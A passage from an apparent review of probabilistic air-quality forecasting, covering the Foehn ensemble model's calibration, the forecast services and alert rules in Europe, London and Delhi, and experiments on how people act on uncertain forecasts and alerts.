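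Conformal prediction can instead treat each past day as a single case. The forecaster divides each hour's absolute error by its typical size at that lead time, estimated from separate data, and keeps only the largest of the 24 results. If there are 19 calibration days and the 18th smallest of these maxima is 2.5, the band extends 2.5 typical errors on either side of the forecast. In the example with a persistence of 0.9, that is ±7.5 µg/m³ at hour 1 and ±17 at hour 24. If the days are exchangeable, the whole measured path stays inside the band at least 90% of the time. The band is narrower when errors at different hours are strongly related. As with a single interval, nine calibration days are enough for a finite band, but the guarantee fails when the season or the emissions change.

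### A week of maps from Foehn

Foehn forecasts up to seven days ahead for all inhabited land, so it is a test of several of these ideas together. Kheder and colleagues trained it on data from 2017–2020, adjusted it on 2021 and tested it on 2022. It forecasts each day directly from the start day, not from the previous day's forecast.

A separate program estimates where pollution will come from by releasing virtual air particles at each place on the target day and following them backwards through the forecast wind. About three-quarters of the air that arrives the next day was near the ground on the start day. That share falls to less than half after three days and a sixth after a week, so the starting pollution gradually loses influence. Adding this transport information lowered the CRPS by about 6% one day ahead and by half as much at three days, with no significant gain after that.

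Adding data on the emissions that air picks up along its path lowered the CRPS by 6–8% for forecasts two to seven days ahead. But over most of Africa, where emission records miss many sources, the same data made the ensemble mean about 4% less accurate at every lead time. The CRPS there still improved at long lead times, but only because the ensemble became wider. Kheder and colleagues made these comparisons before they calibrated the ensemble, when its main fault was too little spread.

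Before calibration, the spread-skill ratio on 2021 data was 0.51 one day ahead and 0.43 after a week. If the errors followed a bell curve, 90% intervals would cover roughly 60% and 52% of outcomes. The CRPS training described earlier raised the ratios to 0.92 and 0.82. In the 2022 test year they were between 0.96 and 0.99 at every lead time, which would give about 89% coverage under the same assumption. Because the ratio is an average, the spread may still be wrong for severe episodes.

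The spread-skill ratio also compares Foehn with the 1 km estimates it learned from, which have errors of their own. Their RMSE against measurements from the six official monitoring networks is 11.0 µg/m³. Foehn's one-day error is about 7 µg/m³ against the estimates over all land and 12.7 against measurements at the stations, so a spread that matched the first error would be little more than half the second. This is only a rough indication because the two errors cover different places, but Kheder and colleagues give no spread-skill ratio against measurements. How well the spread matches the error against measurements probably varies by country. The estimates' error is only 2.4 µg/m³ at Chinese stations, whose readings went into the estimates, but 36.5 at Indian stations.

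### Foehn against single forecasts

At the stations, Foehn's one-day CRPS was 4.3 µg/m³, against 7.9 for the Copernicus (CAMS) forecast and 8.3 for Aurora, a neural network that also issues single forecasts. Part of this gap exists only because the single forecasts have no range. If the CAMS errors followed a bell curve of constant width, adding that spread to each forecast would lower its CRPS by 29%, to about 5.6, and Foehn's CRPS would be about 23% lower than that of CAMS instead of 46%. Comparing Foehn's ensemble mean with CAMS avoids this problem, and its RMSE was 17% lower one day ahead and 12% lower after four days.

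The results for severe days depend on which data are used to set the threshold. Kheder and colleagues used SEDI, a score for detecting rare events on which 1 is perfect. With thresholds taken from the 1 km estimates, Foehn's ensemble mean scored 0.34 at the stations four days ahead, slightly above the 0.33 that CAMS scored one day ahead. With thresholds taken from each station's own readings, the systems tied at one day, and from two days on, CAMS and Aurora were better than Foehn. Persistence scored higher than all of them with the first set of thresholds, at 0.73 one day ahead and 0.47 at four days. However, persistence works only where there is a monitor, whereas Foehn also forecasts for places without one.

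For a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, Foehn's warnings had more than twice the relative economic value of warnings from CAMS or Aurora. But Kheder and colleagues chose Foehn's best probability threshold using the same 2022 data they used to measure this value, which is why they call it a retrospective potential value. They do not describe tuning the warning level for the single forecasts in the same way. A lower warning level for CAMS might narrow the difference, as in the Bangladesh comparison.

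### Smoke, haze and dust

In July 2022, two fires burnt about 18,000 hectares of pine forest in the Gironde, in south-western France. One was next to a bird reserve, where the smoke peaked on 18 July. According to the 1 km estimates, that was the only day between 13 and 26 July when PM2.5 around the reserve exceeded 25 µg/m³. Foehn's forecast from 11 July gave almost no chance of PM2.5 exceeding that level near the fires, because they did not start until 12 July.

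The forecast issued on 13 July, five days ahead, gave at least a 25% chance of an exceedance in 94% of the area that later exceeded the limit. The average probability was 48% inside that area and 12% outside it. Around the reserve, 5 of the 16 members predicted an exceedance, a probability of 31%. But the zone where the forecast showed a likely exceedance was five times too large.

The probability for the reserve stayed between 19% and 31% at every lead time from five days to one, so the forecast did not become more certain as the day approached. An earlier forecast gave 44% for 24 July, which stayed below the limit. A reserve manager with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 would have acted before 18 July, but one with a ratio of 0.5 would not have. One event isn't enough to show whether such probabilities are calibrated. Kheder and colleagues fixed the rule for choosing the day before looking at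 the forecasts, but the rule picked the smokiest day, so the case provides little evidence about false alarms.

Foehn also did well on some episodes without fires. On the two worst days of haze in central Beijing in January 2022, monitors measured 142 and 144 µg/m³, and the forecasts issued the day before gave 140 and 159. Five days ahead, the ensemble underestimated the peak. One and two days before a dust episode in May around Kano, Nigeria, the ensemble gave more than a 50% chance of PM2.5 above 100 µg/m³ there. Three days before, the dust stayed north of the city in most members' forecasts. All members used the same wind forecast.

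### What stands between Foehn and daily use

Foehn cannot yet run in real time at 1 km because estimates of pollution on the start day become available only later, so all its 1 km results are retrospective. Kheder and colleagues also trained a coarser version, on a grid of about 40 km, using only data available in real time. Its RMSE was 9% lower than Aurora's at three days ahead and 12% lower at five. At three days, it was more accurate than Aurora over 79% of the Earth's surface but only about half of the land.

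Among the six networks, Foehn performs worst in India, where it is no more accurate than CAMS or Aurora and its forecasts are 10.9 µg/m³ too low on average. A bias of this size distorts probabilities even if the spread is right. For a forecast of 50 µg/m³ with a standard deviation of 20 µg/m³, the chance of exceeding 60 µg/m³ appears to be 31%, but it is about 52% after correcting the bias. Data from Indian monitors could be used to make this correction, but in places without monitors nobody would know it was needed.

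### Whether the maps form a sequence of days

Within a single day, each of Foehn's members is a coherent map. At scales below 20 km, the members vary as much as the 1 km estimates do in forecasts one and three days ahead. After a week, they vary at least half as much. A city can therefore estimate the chance that at least one of its ten stations exceeds a limit from the share of members in which that happens.

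That assurance doesn't extend from one day to the next, because Foehn draws the map for each day separately, from the start day and that day's weather forecast. Kheder and colleagues don't state whether the members for Monday and Tuesday share the same random noise, and they don't test whether following one member through the week gives a realistic sequence. Even if the noise is the same, the training doesn't reward realistic changes between days.

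Correlation between days matters for decisions about episodes that last several days. Suppose Foehn gives a 50% chance of exceeding a limit on each of three days in a row. If the days are independent in the ensemble, about one member in eight exceeds the limit on all three. But if the real uncertainty is whether a stagnant spell arrives at all, the true chance of exceeding it on all three days is close to 50%. A hospital that plans extra staff only for long episodes would underestimate the risk by about a factor of four if it relied on this ensemble.

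Recursive forecasts with sampled trajectories preserve the dependence between days, because each day starts from the previous day of the same path, but their errors can compound. Direct forecasts avoid this compounding but lose the dependence between days. A Schaake shuffle that uses past three-day episodes as its template could restore that dependence without retraining the model, and a variogram score across days would test whether the shuffle had worked.

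## What forecasting services publish and how authorities act on it

Foehn's probabilities exist only for past dates. The services that schools, hospitals and city governments check each morning mostly publish one value per place and day, even when they derive it from several forecasts.

### Copernicus

The global CAMS forecast comes from a single run of IFS-COMPO. ECMWF accounts for uncertainty when it estimates the current state of the air, and Snell reports that its scientists are reviewing how they allow for errors in the satellite data. But the model starts from one best estimate, and users don't see the uncertainty in it.

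For Europe, the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS) uses eleven chemistry-transport models, run by institutes in different countries. Each model forecasts air quality four days ahead on a grid of about 10 km. CAMS publishes the median of the eleven forecasts for each cell and hour as its main forecast, so a large error in one model barely affects the result. Users can also download the individual models' forecasts and count how many exceed a limit.

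The median alone doesn't show how many models predict a value above the limit. If four of the eleven models put tomorrow's PM2.5 above the limit, the median stays below it, although the raw probability is 4/11, or 36%. The school with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 should then move its sports day. To follow its rule, it would have to look at the third-highest of the eleven values instead of the median, which is the sixth. The raw share also needs the usual correction against past measurements.

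British readers see the forecast as a single number. CERC, a Cambridge firm that models air pollution, publishes a map called *CAMS air quality forecast* that converts the forecast to the UK's Daily Air Quality Index, which runs from 1 to 10, and shows the highest index among four pollutants.

### AIFS-COMPO and the price of an ensemble

On 16 October 2026, ECMWF (2026) published on its website the first charts from AIFS-COMPO, its neural network for forecasting air pollution. The charts are experimental and extend ten days ahead, twice as far as the operational forecast, which remains the benchmark for accuracy. AIFS-COMPO cannot estimate the current state of the air, so each of its forecasts starts from the estimate made for IFS-COMPO.

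Harder and colleagues, who described the model in April 2026, trained it to minimise squared error. In the last stage of training, they ran it forward for up to 24 three-hour steps (three days), which reduced the build-up of errors. Against monitors in North America, Europe and China, it had a lower RMSE than IFS-COMPO in four of six comparisons for PM2.5 and PM10. Its maps look slightly smoother, which Harder and colleagues attribute to coarser training data (a grid of about 80 km) and the squared-error loss.

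AIFS-COMPO produces a single forecast rather than an ensemble, although it could produce an ensemble with little computing. Fifty IFS-COMPO runs would take about 111,000 processor-hours, twice a day, while AIFS-COMPO could make fifty forecasts on one graphics processor in under an hour. Harder and colleagues suggest ensembles and training with the CRPS as future work.

Running AIFS-COMPO many times takes little compute, but an ensemble also needs something to vary between runs. The model doesn't take emissions as an input, so the members could start from different states of the air but could not account for different emissions, for example if a fire spreads or a factory shuts. The model also smooths its forecasts, so an ensemble of them would still give too low a chance of an extreme peak. Training with the CRPS could reduce the smoothing, and Harder and colleagues want to add emissions as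 an input, which would help with varying them.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration runs a national chemistry-transport model that predicts ozone and particles up to three days ahead. Forecasters in state and local agencies combine it with other models and their own judgement, and issue an index value or category for their area. The EPA publishes these on its AirNow website, sometimes with a written discussion. A forecaster can publish "Moderate" whether the chance of "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups" is 5% or 45%, and readers can learn about that difference only from the discussion.

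The UK forecast has the same form. The Met Office supplies Defra, the environment department, with one index value a day for five days at about 5,000 locations. Defra's *What do the forecasts mean?* says that forecasts are more uncertain for longer periods but gives no figures. The forecast is for air away from busy roads. The model's grid boxes are much wider than a street, as the Met Office's *Air quality forecast* explains, so for someone living on a main road the forecast has an extra source of error that the index value doesn't reflect.

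On 27 August 2026 the government launched an alert service based on this forecast. People choose an area, such as their home or a local park, and receive a text message or email when pollution there is forecast to be high (7 to 9 on the index), according to the press release *New air quality alerts service launched* (2026). The press release doesn't mention any option to choose a pollution level or probability.

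A second kind of alert is required by law and triggered by measurements. Defra's *Sprint 13*, a set of design notes for the new service, describes an alert that appears when pollution in a monitoring area exceeds a statutory threshold and expires after 24 hours below it. Defra's *Air Quality Information / Alert Bulletin, 14th August 2026* (2026), for example, reported ozone levels at St Osyth, on the Essex coast, of 184 µg/m³ at 4 p.m., 197 at 5 p.m. and 204 at 6 p.m., against a threshold of 180. Such a notice is hard to dispute because it reports measured levels, but this one reached people after the afternoon it warned about.

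Some residents can get earlier or more frequent warnings from airTEXT, a separate service that sends alerts from "moderate" upwards, as Waverley Borough Council (2026) announced in September. airTEXT suits people with lower cost-loss ratios than the national service does. A person with asthma can therefore choose a warning level by choosing a service, though neither service accounts for how uncertain a particular day's forecast is.

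### Confidence labels in London

London's city government has gone further than most. From February 2018, scientists at King's College London combined three forecasts, from the Met Office, from their own group and from airTEXT, into one band for the whole city. They took the most pessimistic of the three and added a confidence label: "good" if all three agreed, "medium" if two did and "poor" if the worst forecast stood alone. Fuller, Baker and Walton (2020), in *Forecasting Accuracy for Emergency Measures*, checked the results over 449 days. Their scores for forecasts of "moderate" pollution one day ahead, measured at background sites or widely at roadsides, imply these counts:

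| Confidence | Forecasts of "moderate" | "Moderate" measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Medium | 35 | 21 | 60% |
| Poor | 23 | 5 | 22% |

The label works as a rough probability. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 should act on the first two kinds of forecast and ignore the third, while a user with a ratio of 0.2 should act on all three. Without the label, users could not tell which of the 88 forecasts were more likely to be correct. Fuller and colleagues considered warning only when at least two providers agreed, which would have removed 18 wrong forecasts of "moderate" and five correct ones.

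They also concluded that the service missed very few episodes, and their table for "moderate" lists two misses. That table leaves out days forecast as "low". London measured moderate pollution on 66 days. The forecast was "moderate" on 47 of them and "high" on four, so about 15 days, nearly a quarter, had no warning.

The service correctly forecast only one of the four days when pollution reached "high". It had forecast "moderate" for another, and all three providers had forecast "low" for the other two. The providers use different methods, but they all depend on weather forecasts and on emission estimates that don't follow daily changes, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

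### Delhi's staged restrictions

Delhi's forecasts come from the Air Quality Early Warning System, which two government weather institutes launched in 2018 after severe smog in 2016. It simulates pollution up to three days ahead. The Commission for Air Quality Management applies the four-stage Graded Response Action Plan (GRAP) and formally tied it to these forecasts in 2022. The stages are based on the Indian air quality index: 201–300 for Stage I, 301–400 for Stage II, 401–450 for Stage III and above 450 for Stage IV, which keeps polluting vehicles out of the city.

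Ignatious and Rafiuddin (2025), in *How Well Can Delhi Predict Air Quality?*, collected the system's one-day-ahead forecasts from its website for two winters and compared them with the official index. Their published rates give these counts:

| Winter and level | Days that reached it | Forecast | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, above 300 | 92 | 83 | 9 | 12 |
| 2024–25, above 300 | 58 | 54 | 4 | 17 |
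| 2023–24, above 400 | 15 | 1 | 14 | 10 |
| 2024–25, above 400 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 3 |

The forecast was dependable for an air quality index above 300, the level for Stage II. In the first winter, though, severe air (above 400) was no more likely on days when it was forecast. One of the 11 days forecast as severe was severe (9%), compared with 11% of the other 128 days. By the formula for relative economic value, these forecasts were worth less than no forecast to users with any cost-loss ratio. In the second winter, five of the eight days forecast as severe were severe, compared with 7% of the rest. With so few cases, the improvement isn't certain. If the system had been equally good in both winters, a gain this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

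Accuracy, the share of days classified correctly, does not show any of this. For severe air in 2023–24 it was 83%, but a forecaster who never predicted a severe day would have been right on 89% of days. *Air Quality Warning and Integrated Decision Support System for Emissions*, a paper by the system's developers, reports 83% accuracy in its abstract for "very poor" episodes up to three days ahead. The developers' evaluation for 2019–2024, which Ignatious and Rafiuddin cite, found that the system caught 94% of days above 300 but only a third of severe ones, and that about 42% of its severe forecasts were false alarms.

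Part of the error is a steady bias. The model's PM2.5 forecasts were 18 µg/m³ too low on average in the first winter and 25 too low in the second. In the second winter, the shortfall was 36 µg/m³ during the weeks when farmers upwind burn crop stubble. Ignatious and Rafiuddin recommend newer emission data and machine-learning corrections.

They don't propose probabilities, but the system's website shows 13 models for PM2.5 and eight for PM10, from which probabilities could be calculated. In the winter of 2024–25 the two main models disagreed widely about PM10. One averaged 231 µg/m³ against a measured 292, and the other averaged 363 against a measured 306. The measured averages differ because each covers only the hours available for that model. The official bulletin uses one of these models, and the tool that estimates where Delhi's pollution comes from uses the other.

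### Late action and needless action

Officials were supposed to act before the air became severe, but in 2023–24 the commission imposed Stage III three times and Stage IV once, each time after the measured index had crossed the threshold. It used the forecast only for Stage II, where the forecast was reliable.

Part of the delay comes from the index itself, which averages the 24 hours up to 4 p.m. If pollution jumps from 300 to 500 at 10 a.m., that afternoon's figure is about 350, and the official reading doesn't pass 400 until the next day.

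If the commission had imposed Stage III whenever the one-day forecast exceeded 400 in 2023–24, it would have done so on 11 days, ten of them needlessly, and missed 14 severe days. Needless stoppages matter because the building work that Stage III halts employs many day labourers, and studies that Ignatious and Rafiuddin cite estimate that a month's stoppage delays a project by three or four months.

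In September 2024 the commission added a condition to the plan that the predicted level be likely to last, "say three days or more", but a single-valued forecast doesn't give a likelihood. That December the Supreme Court ordered that Stage III begin at a measured index of 350 and Stage IV at 400. The commission then required each stage to begin as soon as the index passed its threshold, even if the forecast had not shown a breach. Lowering the triggers has much the same effect as lowering the cost-loss ratio, with more days of unnecessary restrictions and fewer days when restrictions come late. In the winter of 2024–25 the commission imposed Stage III six times and Stage IV twice, again on measured values.

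The autumn of 2026 was more mixed. Officials imposed Stage I when the air was already "poor" and was forecast to stay so (Senjo M R, 2026, *GRAP Stage 1 imposed in Delhi-NCR as air quality slips to 'poor'*). The Stage II order that IANS reported was also based on both current air quality and a forecast. The Stage III order that Mufti described came before the index reached the plan's original threshold, but at 382 the index had already passed the court's threshold of 350, so the order is weak evidence that officials now act on forecasts alone.

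Ignatious and Rafiuddin note that the effect of the restrictions is unknown, so nobody can yet calculate the right cost-loss ratio for these stages. A project in Berlin found that a lorry ban cut PM10 by 8%, compared with 11% in a simulation. If Stage III had a similarly small effect, officials would need to be fairly sure of a severe day before stopping construction.

### The law on forecast exceedances

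European law allows authorities to act on a forecast but doesn't define how certain it must be. The 2008 air-quality directive defined an alert threshold as a level at which even brief exposure puts the whole population at risk and governments must take immediate steps. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2881, which member states must write into national law by 11 December 2026, adds alert thresholds for PM10 and PM2.5. It also requires authorities to inform the public and apply the emergency measures in their short-term action plans when a threshold is exceeded or, where relevant, when models predict that it will be.

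A threshold is "predicted to be exceeded" when a point forecast is above it, but with a probabilistic forecast, someone has to decide whether a 30% chance counts. National and city governments have so far made such choices in their own ways. Brussels lowers speed limits from 120 to 90 km/h and makes public transport free when predicted pollution passes fixed levels, such as a 24-hour PM2.5 average of 50 µg/m³. The Paris region issues alerts for either observed or forecast breaches. Madrid acts on a measured breach if the weather is expected to persist. A 2012 review cited by Fuller and colleagues found no broad agreement among EU cities on how to combine measurements and forecasts.

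High pollution in London came mostly on isolated days, so measures triggered by one day's measurements and applied the next would have covered only one of the four high days.

### Alerts that combine likelihood and impact

England's heat and cold alerts show how a public warning can include a probability. Until 2023, the main trigger for preparing hospitals and care homes was a 60% chance that the temperature would pass a set level. Using that threshold for everyone assumes a cost-loss ratio of 0.6, which is at the high end for a precaution as cheap as checking on elderly patients.

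Masato, Bone and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the Health Forecasting Alert System for Cold Weather and Heat-Waves*, looked at a one-day heat spike on 1 August 2013, when temperatures passed 30 °C in south-eastern and central England. Two days before, the forecast probability was 60% in the East and South East, which received an alert, and 50% in London, which didn't receive one until the hot day itself.

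Masato and colleagues' prototype used a grid of coloured cells, with likelihood on one axis and health impact on the other. Impact was the expected rise in deaths at the forecast temperature, with example bands starting at 4%, 8% and 16%. In the main demonstration, likelihood depended only on how many days ahead the forecast was made. For the same event, the prototype gave an amber alert across the south-east three days ahead and a red alert for southern and central England the day before. The test covered two past events and didn't count false alarms. Masato and colleagues warn that their example bands would make winter alerts common.

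The UK Health Security Agency and the Met Office adopted the approach in June 2023. Their heat and cold alerts run from green to red in each region of England, and the colour depends on both the likelihood of the weather and its expected effects on health services. A yellow alert can mean a probable modest effect or an unlikely serious one, so users for whom acting or failing to act has unusual consequences need to see the alert's position on the grid of likelihood and impact as well as its colour.

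Fuller and colleagues recommended the same kind of grid for air pollution in London, with agreement between forecasters as the likelihood. The impact axis would need a different scale from the one used for heat. At WHO's estimate of 0.65% more deaths for each extra 10 µg/m³ of PM2.5, a day would need about 60 µg/m³ more than usual to reach the prototype's first band of 4%. Average PM2.5 on London's four high days was between 45 and 63 µg/m³, including the usual level, so all four would have been green on a grid copied from heat.

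### Why agencies publish one category

Agencies mainly argue for clarity. *Using the Daily Air Quality Index (DAQI)*, the UK government's guidance, presents the index as a simple scale in words, numbers and colours, with advice for each band. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Air Pollution* (2026), the minister Emma Hardy said that alerts should be timely, accessible and clear. *Defra report highlights the importance accessible air quality information*, a summary by the solid-fuel heating trade body HETAS, reports that a government review found the index's colours convey alerts well.

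Law and accountability also favour a single category. A court can check whether Delhi's index passed 350, but would find it much harder to decide whether officials should have acted on a 40% chance that it would. Fuller and colleagues think a city would struggle to justify ignoring a forecast of high pollution, and that it needs a very clear definition of an episode before it restricts traffic.

When an agency publishes only a category, someone still has to weigh false alarms against missed episodes, and the public can't see how. London's rule of taking the most pessimistic forecast was one way of weighing them. In 2012 the UK's forecasters concluded, in an annual report held by the national emissions inventory (NAEI), that they had probably been over-cautious and issued too many false alarms of "moderate" pollution.

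Campaigners also object to the levels. Healthy Air Campaign's *Policy vs. reality* complains that during a London pollution spike the mostly "moderate" forecasts came with advice to enjoy outdoor activities as usual, and that pollution far above WHO's limits led to no alert. A lower threshold would meet that complaint without any probabilities, which would help instead on days when pollution might or might not reach the threshold.

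The clarity argument is also weaker than it looks, because an agency can keep the category and add a confidence label, as London did. A city could still write a law that uses both, for example by restricting traffic only when the forecast is "high" with at least medium confidence.

### What a service's record can prove

A service's archive of forecasts and measurements is good evidence of how well it predicts common events. Delhi's two winters include 150 days above 300, enough to establish that the system catches about nine in ten of them. The evidence on severe days is very rough, because the system caught five out of 14, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%.

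Operational services also avoid a weakness of retrospective tests, since their forecasters can't use data from the future. But their records include the effects of authorities' decisions. Delhi's model accounts for restrictions already in force, so a forecast of 390 may mean that the air will stay below "severe" only if the restrictions continue. If an official misread it as a reason to lift them and the air became severe, that day would count as a forecasting error in the archive.

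Practical obstacles make the records harder to use. Delhi's system offers no download of its forecasts, so Ignatious and Rafiuddin had to copy them from the website, where 13 days of the second winter were missing. Services also change their models and emission data, so an old version's hit rate is a poor guide to the current version's performance.

Past forecasts that gave only a single category can't show how useful probabilities would have been. London's confidence labels come closest. They show that a statement of confidence can be informative, but not that it improved anyone's decisions, since the city used the forecasts for public information and had no emergency measures to trigger. To find out whether probabilities improve decisions, an authority would have to record each day's forecast probability, the action it took and the cost of that action. Delhi could start by recording how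 many of the models on its website forecast an index above 400 for the next day.

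## How people respond to uncertain forecasts and to alerts

Researchers have used two methods to study how people respond to forecasts and alerts. Psychologists give volunteers forecasts with and without probabilities, nearly always about weather, and compare their decisions. Economists and epidemiologists compare days with and without a real air-quality alert to see whether people stayed indoors or fell ill less often. Neither kind of study can replace the other, because the real alerts didn't include probabilities and the volunteers weren't exposed to polluted air.

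### A game about icy roads

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, asked students to manage a road maintenance company through a simulated winter. Each day the students saw a forecast of the overnight low, then either paid $1,000 to salt the roads or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The cost-loss ratio is 1/6, so the cheapest policy in the long run is to salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 17%. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports the main finding, and LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details.

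In the first experiment, 304 students played for 120 days. Some saw only a temperature, and others also saw advice or a calibrated chance of freezing. The table shows how much more each group's choices cost per day, on average, than the best possible policy. The last two columns cover days near the 17% threshold.

| Forecast | Extra cost per day | Trust (1–5) | Salted at 10–16% risk | Didn't salt at 17–23% risk |
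|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 51% |
| Plus advice to salt or not | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 51% |
| Plus "20% chance" of freezing | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 65% |
| Plus "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 54% |

Probabilities cut the avoidable cost by about a third and raised trust. They also helped when LeClerc doubled the forecast errors for half of the game, which raised the chance of freezing on most days. On 22 days when salting was the right choice at either level of error, students with probabilities salted more often under the larger errors (72%, compared with 64% under the smaller ones), while the other students salted less often (58%, compared with 63%), as though they had stopped believing the forecast.

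These results come from the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts. Among the 134 who started with the poor ones, probabilities made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved. First impressions of a service may therefore matter as much as its format.

Despite these gains, relative economic value shows that every group would have done better to ignore the forecasts and salt every day, which costs $1,000 a day. With the accurate forecasts, the best policy cost $924 a day, while the students who saw percentages spent about $1,015 and those who saw only temperatures spent about $1,064.

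LeClerc attributes the gambling partly to a known tendency to take risks when every option is a loss. The payment rule may also have encouraged it. Salting every day would have left students with exactly $24,000, and they earned $1 for each $1,000 above that amount, so a student who always salted earned nothing. Many students had run out of virtual money by the last month, and LeClerc dropped that month from the main comparison.

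### Trouble with low probabilities

Percentages helped students avoid needless salting, but made them more likely to skip salting when the risk was between 17% and 23%. Students evidently took a 20% chance to mean that it wouldn't freeze. Of the 155 students who saw a likelihood, 34 named a cut-off for salting. Their cut-offs averaged about 31% for those shown percentages and 27 in 100 for those shown frequencies. Only two students described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

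Someone with severe asthma might need to take precautions even when the chance of smoke is 5% or 10%. If that person reads 10% as "probably fine", a correct probability could leave them worse off than a plain warning would.

The students mostly ignored the advice they received, abandoning it after an average of three days. In a second experiment, with 164 students in the analysis, LeClerc explained the arithmetic behind the advice to one group and its long-run benefit to another. Neither explanation significantly changed costs or trust, although advice reduced errors near the threshold.

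A third experiment combined advice with probabilities. Students who got both spent $1,034 or $1,054 a day, depending on the format, compared with $1,121 for students who got only the temperature. LeClerc recommends the combination. But no group got probabilities without advice, so we can't tell what the advice added. The students who got both also still failed to salt on more than half of the days when the risk was just above the threshold.

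*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), a review, also concludes that people's choices fall short of the optimum but come closer to it when they are given probabilities. It suggests that people may find it easier to keep a risk below a level they can accept than to work out expected costs. An air-quality service could therefore ask subscribers once how large a chance of bad air they will tolerate, then compare each day's forecast with that limit for them.

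### Percentages, ranges and words

Percentages and "days like this" wording worked about equally well in the salting game, with no significant difference between them. The "days like this" wording does make clear that the number refers to days. People may not know whether a bare "30% chance" of unhealthy air means 30% of the city or 30% of the day.

Readers can misread ranges in a different way. When a forecast gives PM2.5 as "20 to 60", some take 20 for the overnight low and 60 for the rush-hour peak, although the range expresses uncertainty about the daily average. The mistake is easy to make because pollution does rise and fall during the day. "There is a 5% chance that the daily average will be above 60" is much harder to misread this way, and it gives schools and people with asthma the probability they need. An agency that publishes a range should say that the range describes the daily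 average and how often the average falls outside it.

*Communication of uncertainty in temperature forecasts* describes an experiment in which students chose the most probable outcome from a forecast. A table and a bar graph of the uncertainty both improved their choices on average, but in some cases the extra information worsened them. Joslyn (2021) sums up years of such work in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* and reports that numerical estimates of uncertainty help people regardless of education, provided that the format suits the decision.

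Agencies sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of health messages, suggests that how uncertainty is expressed matters more than whether it is admitted. It reports that a vague sentence such as "there is some uncertainty around this estimate" can lower trust more than a numerical range does, though the effects are small. It also reports that people may prefer narrow ranges to wide ones. This is a problem for air-quality forecasters because many of the intervals in past tests were too narrow, and an overconfident service could look better to the public than one that reports its uncertainty accurately.

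In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, people were less willing to wear glasses as protection against COVID-19 when told how uncertain the benefit was. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary also lowered trust in the Norwegian trial, while the US trial showed no significant drop. The uncertainty in these trials was about whether the precaution works, whereas a smoke forecast leaves people unsure whether the danger will come. An alert that expresses both kinds of uncertainty could easily lead people to do nothing.

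### Does crying wolf matter?

Low cost-loss ratios lead to many false alarms, and forecasters fear that these teach people to ignore warnings. LeClerc tested this with a new version of the game, in a study later published as LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. The penalty was now $5,000, so salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 20%. A computer advised students on whether to salt, and LeClerc varied the chance of freezing at which it recommended salting. Half the groups also saw the probability of freezing. The analysis covered 354 students, who each played through 60 days, 18 of them with a freeze.

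| Advice to salt from | Days with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes caught | Daily cost, advice only | Daily cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 18 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 16 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 12 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 7 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students made the costliest decisions when the computer recommended salt at a 10% chance, which produced very frequent false alarms. But raising the trigger from 20% to 30% to reduce false alarms did not significantly improve cost, trust or compliance. Showing the probability beside the advice cut the daily cost by $59 and made students follow the advice more often.

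Students said they trusted the advice more when it gave fewer false alarms, but it had no effect on their choices at the 40% trigger, where trust was highest. Surveys of trust in an alert service may therefore be a poor measure of whether people act on it.

Even the most reliable advice in the test was wrong more than half the time, so the test can't show how people treat alerts that are usually right, such as Delhi's forecasts of an index above 300.

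### The few experiments on air quality

Few experiments have tested air-quality information that includes uncertainty. In one user study, researchers compared ordinary pollution maps, which show a single estimate or individual sensor readings, with maps that also showed uncertainty, for example as a field of dots representing possible levels. People who saw the uncertainty said they would cut back more on physical activity.

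More caution isn't necessarily better, since the right amount depends on the true risk and on how much the runner loses by cancelling a run. The result also differs from that of the salting game, where probabilities made students less cautious at low risks. This may be because a one-colour map doesn't show that the air could be worse, so showing the spread gives people a new reason to worry, whereas a forecast of 34 °F already suggests that freezing is close, so adding a 20% chance of freezing can reassure them.

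No experiment covered here tested whether people make better decisions, scored against costs, when air-quality forecasts include probabilities. Applying the salting results to smoke or ozone therefore means extrapolating from students who decided whether to salt roads against ice, with money at stake.

### Smog alerts in Los Angeles

In *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health*, Neidell (2008) studied smog alerts in southern California in the 1990s. State law required an alert whenever forecast ozone reached 0.20 parts per million, and Neidell used that rule to isolate the effect of the alert itself.

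Days with alerts differ from other days in ways that affect outings, such as being hotter and sunnier. But a day with a forecast of 0.19 is much like a day with a forecast of 0.20, and only the second gets an alert. If attendance at an outdoor attraction rises smoothly with the forecast and then drops suddenly at 0.20, the alert is the likely cause. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Neidell checked that temperature, humidity and carbon monoxide didn't jump at the same point.

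The data were daily attendance figures for 1989–1997 from the Los Angeles Zoo and the Griffith Park Observatory. Alerts lowered attendance at the zoo by 12–15%, or roughly 600 to 700 of its 4,800 daily visitors. Zoo attendance fell more among children and older people, by 19–24%. The drop at the observatory was smaller, at 6% by one method and a statistically insignificant 3% by another, perhaps because it is also open in the evening, when ozone is low. Attendance at baseball games, which are mostly at night, did not change significantly, as Neidell expected.

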